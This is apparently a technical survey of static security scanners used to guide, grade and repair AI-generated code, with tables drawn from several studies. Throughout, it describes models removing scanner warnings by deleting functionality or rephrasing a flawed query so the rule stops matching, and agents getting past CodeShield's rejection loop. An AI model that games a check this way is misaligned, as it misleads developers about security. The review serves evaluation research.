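A successful attack gives the developer an input that proves the flaw. As *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out, this takes a varied set of tests that reach the unsafe behavior, and writing them by hand is expensive. Here is a function that a test could easily pass by mistake:

```python
def search(cur, name, status=None):
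    q = "SELECT * FROM records WHERE name = ?"
    if status is not None:
        q += " AND status = '" + status + "'"
    cur.execute(q, (name,))
```

An attack through `name` fails because that value goes in through a placeholder. An attack through `status` succeeds, but testing reveals the flaw only if a test tries that attack. A functional test with `status="open"` would run every line of the function without revealing the flaw. SECODEPLT's Python tests run 91% of the lines on average, which is a good sign for the tests but doesn't rule out misses of this kind.

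B608 would miss this flaw too. Taint analysis would report it if it treated the function's parameters as sources, even if no test supplied a status.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from any address so that the tests can reach it, but scanners often warn about this setting. If a model changes the setting in response, nothing can connect and every attack fails. Lunghi and colleagues note that the attack rate then falls although the code is no safer. Counting only programs that also pass the functional tests removes this error.

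### Harm from the run itself

Running a program to find out whether it is dangerous also executes any harmful code it contains. Containers limit the damage but also restrict what the program can do during the test. Pourleyli and colleagues switched off the network and provided no outside services, which may explain some of their 46 inconclusive verdicts. A malicious program could also check for a network connection and, if there is none, do nothing harmful until it runs outside the container.

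A check that decides whether generated code may run can't depend on first running that code unprotected, because that run could do the damage the check is meant to prevent. A scanner can report a call such as `os.system("rm -r *")` before it deletes any files.

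## Experiments that feed scanner findings back to the model

A developer can send a scanner's report back to the model and ask for a new version instead of blocking the flagged code. Models are good at removing the warnings, but several experiments didn't test whether the new code was also safer. In one that did, scanner feedback significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons. It significantly raised the share of programs that were both working and secure in only two.

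### Four answers to one warning

Suppose Bandit flags the query in program 1 and the model submits a revision. The table gives the results of three checks: Bandit's rule B608, a functional test that looks up Alice, and an attack that enters `' OR TRUE; --`.

| Revision | Warning from B608 | Finds Alice | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, unchanged | yes | yes | yes |
| Program 3, query built in steps | no | yes | yes |
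| The function with its query deleted | no | no | no |
| Program 6, with a placeholder | no | yes | no |

A loop that runs until Bandit reports nothing will accept any of the last three programs, although only program 6 fixes the vulnerability. The functional test catches the deletion, but program 3 passes that test. Distinguishing program 3 from program 6 requires an attack, a careful reader or a taint tool.

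A model could write program 3 just to tidy the code, without intending to hide the flaw. A loop that retries until Bandit reports no warning would still favor such programs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of a model's revisions use a placeholder, 10% look like program 3, and the rest still trigger the warning. One in seven of the programs the loop accepts would then be flawed.

### One scanner for both feedback and grade

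*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* tested five open models on 1,404 prompts from a corrected version of CyberSecEval, whose detector scanned each answer. The model then received its earlier attempts, the weakness types the detector had found and some short hints, and tried again. Over three rounds, the average share of answers that passed the detector rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Six percentage points of that gain came in the first round. By the last round, about 1–2% of answers were going from secure to insecure, so the researchers recommend one round by default, and more only for answers the detector still flags.

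The same detector supplied the hints and graded the answers, and nobody ran the code. The researchers counted an answer as insecure if it was incomplete or mixed explanations with the code. But a complete program that no longer did its task still counted as secure, as did one whose flaw had changed into a form the detector has no rule for. The study therefore can't show how much of the gain was real.

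Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, compared repairs with and without scanner findings. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 prompts, with ten runs per model in each setup. In both setups, the model reviewed the code for weaknesses, received background on related attacks along with advice on safe Python, and rewrote the code. In one setup it also received the findings from CodeQL and Bandit, which then scanned the rewritten code.

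The programs started with an average of 1.34 scanner findings each. This average fell by 42% when the models rewrote the programs without being given the findings, and by 57% when they were given them. The 42% reduction is better evidence of repair, because the scanners that measured the 57% reduction had also guided the rewriting. The extra reduction from providing the findings ranged from two percentage points for Sonnet 5 to 20 for Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5.

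Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one type of finding that the original program didn't have. Surikov didn't test whether the rewritten programs still worked, so some of the reductions may come from deleted code.

### Interrupting the model as it writes

Lunghi and colleagues graded the generated code with different checks from those used to guide the model. In their two new methods, Semgrep scans the unfinished program after each line if the code so far is valid. When Semgrep raises an alert, the software removes the flagged code and tells the model about the problem before the model continues. One method, Comment, inserts the alert into the code as a comment. The other, Steering, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and tells the model to apply the fix only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

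The comparison also included two methods that revise finished programs. In FDSP, the model reads Bandit's report, proposes several fixes and tries them until Bandit reports nothing. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own code without a scanner.

The most favorable test was RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks selected because Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solutions. RiskyPy has no security tests, so a language model judged the programs. To check the judge, two experts labelled 50 programs. They agreed on only 33, and the judge gave the same label on 28 of those.

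The table shows the change on RiskyPy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without feedback.

| Method | Guide | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: works, no warnings | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: works, secure | Qwen2.5-72B: works, no warnings | Qwen2.5-72B: works, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDSP | Bandit | +43.8 | +13.7 | +27.9 | −4.1 |
| FDSP | Semgrep | +48.4 | +9.1 | +29.7 | −4.6 |
| Comment | Semgrep | +12.3 | −6.8 | +28.8 | +0.5 |
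| Steering | Semgrep | +47.0 | +11.9 | +25.1 | −4.1 |
| Self-Refine | none | +16.4 | +11.0 | −0.5 | −9.1 |

The only significant security gains were DeepSeek's with Bandit-guided FDSP, Steering and Self-Refine. A smaller Qwen model had no security gain from any method.

Before any feedback, 52.5% of DeepSeek's programs worked and were secure, but only 10% worked and had no warnings. Many of the warnings were therefore about safe code, and removing them improved the scan results without making the code safer. So the gap between the two measures doesn't mean that the models hid dozens of flaws.

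Self-Refine's result suggests that DeepSeek could have achieved much of its improvement without a scanner. But steering used only 1.7 times as many output tokens as a single attempt, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP with Bandit and 18.3 times for Self-Refine.

Results also depended on the kind of fix. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one is a small local change, and in Steering, fixes for that warning did more good than harm on two of the three models. Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of its 33 `eval` cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23.

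A model that acts on a false alarm, which a developer could ignore, may break a working program. On BaxBench, the models removed the network setting that the tests depend on in 79 of the 83 cases where Semgrep warned about it, despite being told to put the task first. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications open to a successful attack fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted every attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

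### Bandit, Semgrep or CodeQL as the guide

FDSP is the only method that Lunghi and colleagues ran with two scanners, Semgrep and Bandit. On RiskyPy, the choice of scanner made little difference. On BaxBench, 44.0% of DeepSeek's applications worked after Semgrep-guided repair, but only 2.4% did after Bandit-guided repair. They attribute the gap to changes to the network address. This is puzzling because, by their own count, Bandit flagged under 1% of DeepSeek's original applications, so the result is a poor basis for preferring Semgrep.

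They didn't try CodeQL, which is too slow to run after every line, and they acknowledge that more precise data-flow analysis could change their results. Surikov gave the models CodeQL's and Bandit's findings together, so that experiment can't separate the effects of the two tools either. It is still unknown whether a data-flow tool would guide models better than a syntax-tree scanner.

### Code that passes because it is gone

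In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) re-examined four methods for making models write safer code. Earlier evaluations had relied mainly on CodeQL to check security, and had used a separate set of tasks to test whether the code worked. Dai and colleagues checked the same programs for both security and function, using more than 2,300 Python tasks, and added the scanners Bandit and Bearer.

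CodeQL passed nearly 100% of the programs, including those from the unmodified models, which left almost no room to measure an improvement. The pass rates from Bandit and Bearer were about 25 percentage points lower for most models. The researchers also checked a small sample by hand, which they say had 44 programs, although their counts add up to 42. Of the 21 programs they judged vulnerable, CodeQL flagged two, Bandit three and Bearer nine.

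Of the four methods, only PromSec has a scanner in its loop. It keeps rewriting the prompt until Bandit finds no issues in the resulting code. The table shows its effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 1,140 of the tasks.

| Check | Without PromSec | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No warning from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| No warning from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| No warning from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
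| Passes the tests and all three scanners | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Bearer wasn't used to guide the code, but the pass rate under Bearer rose about as much as under Bandit, so adding a second scanner without functional tests wouldn't have exposed the problem. The scanners also disagreed about two models on the other set of tasks, where PromSec improved the code's results under Bandit but worsened them under Bearer.

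To find out why programs had stopped working, the researchers read DeepSeek-Coder answers in cases where the original program worked but had a warning, and the new one had no warning but didn't work. PromSec had turned 43% of the model's working but insecure answers into such programs, 63 in all. In 58 of them, the vulnerable code had been deleted. Across all four methods, it had been deleted in 143 of 183 programs, and another eight were junk, such as the word "task" repeated. One answer from the CodeGuard+ method contained only import statements and the first line of a function. These counts exclude programs that still worked after their warnings vanished, so they don't show what share of all vanished warnings came from deletion.

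Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, found a similar pattern on other tasks. CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60% didn't work and only 13.3% passed both the functional and the security tests. (Their combined check gives 15.5%, which can't be right, because it also requires programs to pass those tests.)

Tessa and colleagues also tried to confuse PromSec with misleading comments and useless code. Its security score, as measured by Bandit, rose every time, from 88% to as much as 98%. They suspect the increase came from superficial fixes that pass the scan, but they don't show any working programs where this happened.

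### Warnings as a training signal

Researchers can also use scanner findings to train a model, by rewarding it for code that raises no warnings. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) based 60% of the reward on how well a program ran and 40% on Bandit's findings. The evaluation used only 20 prompts per model. Bandit reported nothing in any of the programs, even those from the model without this training, so the experiment gives no evidence that the security reward helped.

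At least 40% of each model's programs in that evaluation weren't valid Python. Bandit finds no issues in a file it can't parse, so by the published formula, a program with a syntax error still scored 0.4 out of 1.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* replaces the scanner with a language model trained to recognize vulnerabilities, partly because scanners are slow and miss many weakness types. Empty code would always count as safe, so the reward also depends on how close the program stays to the original answer in length and syntax-tree shape. This discourages deletion, but it wouldn't necessarily discourage a change from program 1 to program 3, because three extra lines in a 20-line function are well within the 50% growth that the reward allows. The trained model reads the whole program, though, so it might detect a flaw that B608 misses.

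### Has a model turned program 1 into program 3?

Because of how the rules work, there is a risk that a model will split up a query and the scanner will no longer flag it, but none of these studies reports this happening.

Lunghi and colleagues came closest by tracing what happened after each kind of alert that interrupted Steering. There were 780 cases across the three models, each pairing a program with a rule. Steering solved the problem in 80 cases and broke a working program in 107. The researchers call another 57 cases "silenced" because the alert was gone and the program worked, but it was still insecure. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the model hid the flaw, because they judged each program as a whole and the remaining weakness could be unrelated. None of the 11 rules that interrupted Steering was about SQL, so these cases couldn't include a change from program 1 to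 program 3.

FDSP used Bandit, but Lunghi and colleagues didn't trace its alerts. Their version ignored low-confidence reports, so a model could have silenced B608 just by storing the query in a variable first, as program 2 does.

Dai and colleagues read 183 broken programs and found that eight still had a vulnerability that the scanners missed. None of the eight came from PromSec, the only method with a scanner in its loop.

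### A check that didn't guide the code

An experiment gives more reliable results if it grades the code with a check that wasn't used to produce it, and tests security and function on the same program. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that grading with the scanner that guided the model overstates the benefit. Dai and colleagues recommend using several scanners together with functional tests.

A second scanner is only partly independent if its rules are similar to the first's. Bandit and Semgrep both look for `eval`, `pickle` and shell commands, and their warning rates fell together on RiskyPy. Ruff's copy of B608 would also pass program 3. A taint tool would be a more useful second check, provided the program contains a source the tool recognizes.

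Security tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the program builds its query. In *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024), annotators checked that the secure version of each program passed every test and that the insecure version failed at least one security test. Lunghi and colleagues later used these tests for one of their benchmarks.

Researchers can use a language model to assess programs that have no tests, but they need to check its accuracy first. In the sample that Dai and colleagues labelled by hand, Llama 3.3 classified every program as vulnerable, and Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 18 of the 21 secure ones.

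## Scanners in daily use

In daily use, a scan has to finish before the developer moves on, and someone has to deal with its reports. Meta has published figures on this for two of its tools, CodeShield and Pysa. Outside researchers have had to rely on public material, such as generated code on GitHub.

### CodeShield

CodeShield scans code that a language model has just written. Meta released it with its Llama 3 models and later made it part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of safeguards for AI agents (programs that let a language model take actions such as editing files). Like CyberSecEval's detector, CodeShield uses Semgrep patterns and regular expressions, and it covers more than 50 weakness types.

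Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe two passes:

1. A quick pass with light pattern matching takes about 60 milliseconds. Code that raises no concern goes no further.
2. Code that the quick pass flags gets a more thorough static analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average.

In Meta's deployment, the quick pass is enough for about 90% of inputs, usually taking under 70 milliseconds in total. The other 10% can take more than 300 milliseconds. The average wait is probably around a tenth of a second, which is short compared with the time a model takes to write the code.

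Running the quick pass first reduces recall because the thorough analysis only receives code that the quick pass flagged. The thorough analysis can dismiss false alarms, but it can't recover flaws that the quick pass missed. If the quick patterns don't match program 3, it goes unreported even if the thorough analysis would have flagged it.

Meta reports 96% precision and 79% recall for CodeShield. Meta's 2023 validation of the CyberSecEval detector had the same figures and sample size, so both results probably come from the same test. If so, they show how well the rules did on benchmark answers, and the accuracy of CodeShield's two passes on Meta's daily traffic is unknown.

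Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate the tool with an agent that has to filter users by email domain. The agent copies this line from a popular web post:

```python
"SELECT * FROM users WHERE email LIKE '" + domain + "'"
```

When CodeShield rejects a change, the agent tries again until a version passes. The LlamaFirewall paper concludes that "unsafe code never lands", but it also reports 79% recall, which means that the scanner passes about one in five insecure answers. As in the earlier repair loops, the agent can also get past the scanner by rewriting a rejected query in a form that the rules don't match. The paper also acknowledges that CodeShield can miss flaws that depend on context.

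### Pysa at Instagram

Pysa, Meta's taint analyzer, takes about an hour to check a proposed change to Instagram's server code. Facebook's *Pysa*, written before the company became Meta, has an example of what the extra time buys. An engineer wants to load a user's record and pictures at the same time instead of one after the other:

```python
# before
user = load_user(user_id)
pictures = load_pictures(user.id)

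# after
user, pictures = await asyncio.gather(
    load_user(user_id),
    load_pictures(user_id))
```

In another file, `load_pictures` puts its argument into an SQL query with an f-string. Before the change, that argument was the ID from a valid user's record. Afterwards it is whatever the visitor sent, so the query is open to attack.

The edited lines contain no SQL. Bandit's rule B608 would report the f-string, but it would have done so before the change too, when the query was harmless. A developer who had already dismissed that warning would get no new one. Pysa can report the change because the change connects the source to the sink.

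Facebook sorted the 330 issues that Pysa reported in proposed changes during the first half of 2020:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 49 | 15% |
| Real, but less severe because of mitigating circumstances | 131 | 40% |
| False alarm | 150 | 45% |

Pysa's precision was 55%. Facebook accepted so many false alarms because it had designed Pysa to miss as little as possible. It sent the results of noisier checks to security engineers instead of the developer, and tuned some checks until every report was valid. A small team with no security engineers would find this harder.

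Pysa also detected 44% of all the security issues that Facebook's engineers found in Instagram's server code in those six months. Its recall was at most 44%, because the total leaves out flaws that neither Pysa nor anyone else found. Its recall on injection flaws alone may have been higher, since the total probably includes missing permission checks and other flaws that taint analysis can't detect.

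These figures are old and describe human-written code, since GitHub Copilot launched only in 2021. Facebook (2021) described static analysis as one of several layers, along with runtime monitoring, code review and bug bounties.

### Generated code on GitHub

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot", which programmers sometimes leave in comments to mark AI-written code. They excluded solutions to programming exercises and kept 733 Python and JavaScript files, 672 of them from Copilot. They scanned every file with CodeQL, then scanned the Python files with Bandit and the JavaScript files with ESLint.

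Two of the researchers independently read the reports. They discarded false alarms and any flaws in lines that a person seemed to have written. After this review, 29.5% of the Python files and 24.2% of the JavaScript files still had at least one weakness. The files had 628 weaknesses in all, including 62 code injections, 39 shell-command injections and 27 SQL injections.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, ran a similar search in February 2024 and analyzed 7,117 files, mostly from ChatGPT. They used CodeQL alone and found weaknesses in 12.1% of the files.

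| | Fu and colleagues | Schreiber and Tippe |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 733 | 7,117 |
| Scanners | CodeQL, plus Bandit or ESLint | CodeQL |
| Manual review of reports | yes | none described |
| Python files with a weakness | 29.5% | 16.2% (ChatGPT), 18.5% (Copilot) |
| JavaScript files with a weakness | 24.2% | 8.7% (ChatGPT), 9.0% (Copilot) |

Both samples depend on programmers crediting the tool, and Schreiber and Tippe suspect that students and beginners leave such comments more often. It is also hard to tell where the generated code ends. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment as generated, but half of the first weaknesses were more than about 43 lines below it, where a person may have written the code. Neither study covers models released after February 2024.

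Schreiber and Tippe also rank the AI tools by lines of code per weakness, but this ranking is unreliable. They give 1,739 lines for Copilot's Python and 399 for ChatGPT's, which makes Copilot look much safer. Dividing their total lines by their total weaknesses gives about 163 for Copilot and 229 for ChatGPT, which puts ChatGPT ahead. The order also reverses for JavaScript and TypeScript. The published figures may be averages of each file's ratio, in which case a few long files with one weakness each could raise them a lot.

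Fu and colleagues also asked Copilot Chat to repair 295 of the weaknesses. Its built-in fix command removed 19.3% of them, and a prompt that included the scanners' warnings removed 55.5%. With the warnings, Copilot Chat fixed 54 of 55 cases of weak random numbers, which usually need only a different function. It fixed only six of 42 code injections and none of 15 shell-command injections. One Bandit rule reports `subprocess` calls even when they don't use a shell, so deleting the call may have been the only way to remove some of those 15 warnings. The researchers used the same scanners to judge the repairs and didn't test whether the programs still worked.

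### Why the counts depend on the scanner

Copilot's Python files had a weakness rate of 18.5% in one study, while the mostly Copilot-written Python files in Fu and colleagues' study had a rate of 29.5%. The code may have differed, but Fu and colleagues' use of Bandit as well as CodeQL probably explains much of the gap. They removed only 14 Bandit reports and two ESLint reports as duplicates of CodeQL's. Bandit appears to account for 235 of the 387 Python weaknesses, so CodeQL alone would have produced a much lower count.

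Precision and recall together determine the share of files that a scanner flags:

flagged share = true share × recall ÷ precision

People graded 1,080 GPT-4o samples in that study and found 39% of them vulnerable. Based on the study's precision and recall, CodeQL flags 20% of the samples and Semgrep flags 40%. A researcher using only Semgrep would have reported twice the vulnerability rate of one using only CodeQL.

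Fu and colleagues reviewed the scanners' reports manually, which removes false alarms but doesn't find anything the scanners missed. The measured share is then the true share × recall. For the GPT-4o samples, this would give 13% with CodeQL and 21% with Semgrep, well below the true 39%. Fu and colleagues' rates should be too low for the same reason.

The study's definition of a weakness raises the rates. The 628 weaknesses include seven cases of dead code and 14 calls with the wrong number of arguments, which are usually code-quality problems. The largest group is weak random numbers, with 114 cases. Bandit reports ordinary uses of Python's `random` module regardless of what the program does with the result, and about 16% of the Python files were for games, where predictable random numbers seldom cause harm.

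Counts by weakness type also depend on who assigns the types. Fu and colleagues changed the CWE number on 55 of Bandit's 235 reports. For example, Bandit classifies starting a program without its full path as shell-command injection, but they moved these cases to a category for unsafe search paths. A study that kept Bandit's CWE numbers would have reported more shell-command injection in the same files.

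### Running a program from its syntax tree

Some agents run the code they write before anyone has read it. smolagents, a free library from the AI company Hugging Face, lets developers build agents that act by writing Python. The *smolagents documentation* warns that malicious code could delete files, misuse cloud resources or online services, and compromise the network.

As a precaution, smolagents runs generated code in Hugging Face's own Python interpreter rather than the ordinary one. According to Hugging Face, this interpreter loads the program's syntax tree and executes it one operation at a time. It permits only certain imports, but Hugging Face's *Python code executors* lists a setting that lets the user permit more.

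Bandit misses any dangerous function that isn't on its list. If a check uses a list of permitted imports instead, leaving out a module stops harmless programs that need it. This is the safer way to fail when the check decides whether code can run, although users may respond by permitting more modules than they need. Each permitted module gives the agent's code everything that module can do.

Executing the tree also avoids some of the guesswork in scanning it. A scanner has to work out in advance what `q` might hold at the last line of program 3. An interpreter that reaches that line has the finished string in memory, however many statements or functions built it. But the interpreter only limits what a program can use. It doesn't detect injection, because the string doesn't show which characters came from a visitor. If the user has given the agent access to a database, the interpreter therefore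 has no basis for treating program 3 differently from program 5.

Checking during the run can also come too late. If a program changes records and then tries to import a forbidden module, the interpreter stops at the import, after the records have changed.

Hugging Face calls its interpreter a "first layer of security" and tells users that "no solution will be 100% safe". By default, the code runs in the user's own environment, so a mistake in the interpreter or in the list of imports could expose whatever that user can reach. Hugging Face therefore offers more secure ways to run the code, though they take more work to set up, and it calls the choice of method critical for security.

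Running code in a container or on a separate machine restricts which files and networks it can reach. Unlike scanning, this doesn't depend on detecting dangerous code. But it doesn't protect anything inside the container or machine, so an agent that needs a real database or password to do its job can still misuse it.

### Screening files for a language model

Having a language model read every file is slow and costs money, so some teams use a scanner to choose which files the model reads. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, measured the savings on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. They looked for packages written to do harm, such as stealing data, rather than for accidental flaws. Three of the researchers work at Socket, which uses the tested system, SocketAI, commercially.

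In SocketAI, the model writes several reports on a file, critiques them and produces a final one. The researchers ran it on 18,754 files from 5,115 packages, 2,180 of which were malicious. They also ran 39 CodeQL queries that earlier researchers had written for npm malware. CodeQL flagged 4,146 files, so screening with it first would have cut the number of files the model had to analyze by 77.9%.

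| | All files | Files that CodeQL flagged | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files for the model to read | 18,754 | 4,146 | 77.9% |
| Cost with GPT-3.5 | $126 | $49 | 60.9% |
| Cost with GPT-4 | $2,014 | $482 | 76.1% |

CodeQL took one day, while each model took 24. Socket checks about 17 million package versions a quarter. At the study's cost per version, checking them with GPT-4 would cost about $6 million a quarter without screening and $1.4 million with it. Prices have changed since these 2023 models, but sending far fewer files to the model is still worthwhile at that scale.

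The researchers didn't report how accurate the combination was. Separately, CodeQL had 75% precision and 97% recall, while GPT-4 had 99% precision and 95% recall. CodeQL missed 60 malicious packages and GPT-4 missed 90. The combination would miss 90 if the two sets overlap completely and 150 if they don't overlap at all, so its recall would be between about 93% and 96%. Recall could be lower still, because CodeQL may have flagged a harmless file in a malicious package but not the dangerous one, which GPT-4 then would not scan.

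Recall on new malware would probably be worse because, as Zahan and colleagues point out, the CodeQL queries were developed with the same collection of past malware that the experiment used. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) rebuilt SocketAI from its published description because the code isn't public.

Screening may also prevent some of the model's mistakes. GPT-3.5 misclassified 195 harmless packages as malicious, and in 173 of these cases it made up the evidence, mostly for empty or nearly empty files. One file contained only the words "place holder", but the model's output described it as code that was probably collecting system information and sending it to a server. CodeQL would have had nothing to flag in a file like that, so screening would have kept it from reaching the model.

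### Whether a model should start from a scanner's report

OpenAI decided against this for Codex Security, its agent for finding vulnerabilities. In OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), SAST stands for static application security testing, the industry's name for scanning source code for security flaws. OpenAI gives three reasons:

- The report could draw the agent towards the places where the scanner had already looked, and away from kinds of flaw that the scanner doesn't cover.
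- It could carry over the scanner's assumptions, for example that a certain function makes text safe. The agent might then only confirm or dismiss reports instead of investigating for itself.
- It would be harder for OpenAI to tell what the agent had discovered and what it had copied from the scanner.

The third reason matters to a developer who wants to measure and improve an agent, but a customer who wants as many flaws fixed as possible has less reason to care which tool found them.

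The second has more force, because scanners do have trouble with checks that don't work. OpenAI's example is a program that checks a web address against a list of permitted patterns, decodes it and then redirects the visitor there:

```python
url = data["redirect_url"]
if ALLOWED.match(url):
    redirect(unquote(url))
```

The program checks the encoded text but uses the decoded text. As with the `startswith` check on file paths, a taint tool that counts this check as a sanitizer reports nothing, and an agent relying on the tool might not examine that code. OpenAI cites a 2024 flaw of this type in Express, a popular JavaScript web framework.

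Codex Security starts by reading the whole project. It extracts small pieces of code, tests them with many inputs and tries to trigger the suspected flaw. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, it runs these tests in a temporary, isolated container and attaches the output as evidence. OpenAI claims this produces fewer false alarms than traditional scanners alone.

Other developers start from static analysis. The 2026 Java system described earlier limits its language model to calls on CodeQL's list of sinks. OpenAI wants to avoid this narrowing, but it means the model doesn't have to read the rest of the program. Fu and colleagues recommend a similar order for generated code, in which a scanner checks the code first, a model repairs what the scanner found, and then the scanner and a person check the result.

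OpenAI still recommends scanners for enforcing coding standards and for finding known patterns and simple paths from source to sink. It also accepts that their reports can help a model with narrow, well-known types of flaw. Building a query by joining strings is a very well-known flaw. A team could also show the agent the scanner's report only after the agent has reviewed the project. This would avoid steering the agent at the start, but the agent would have to read just as much. OpenAI's post gives no figures for how many flaws its agent finds with and without a scanner's report.
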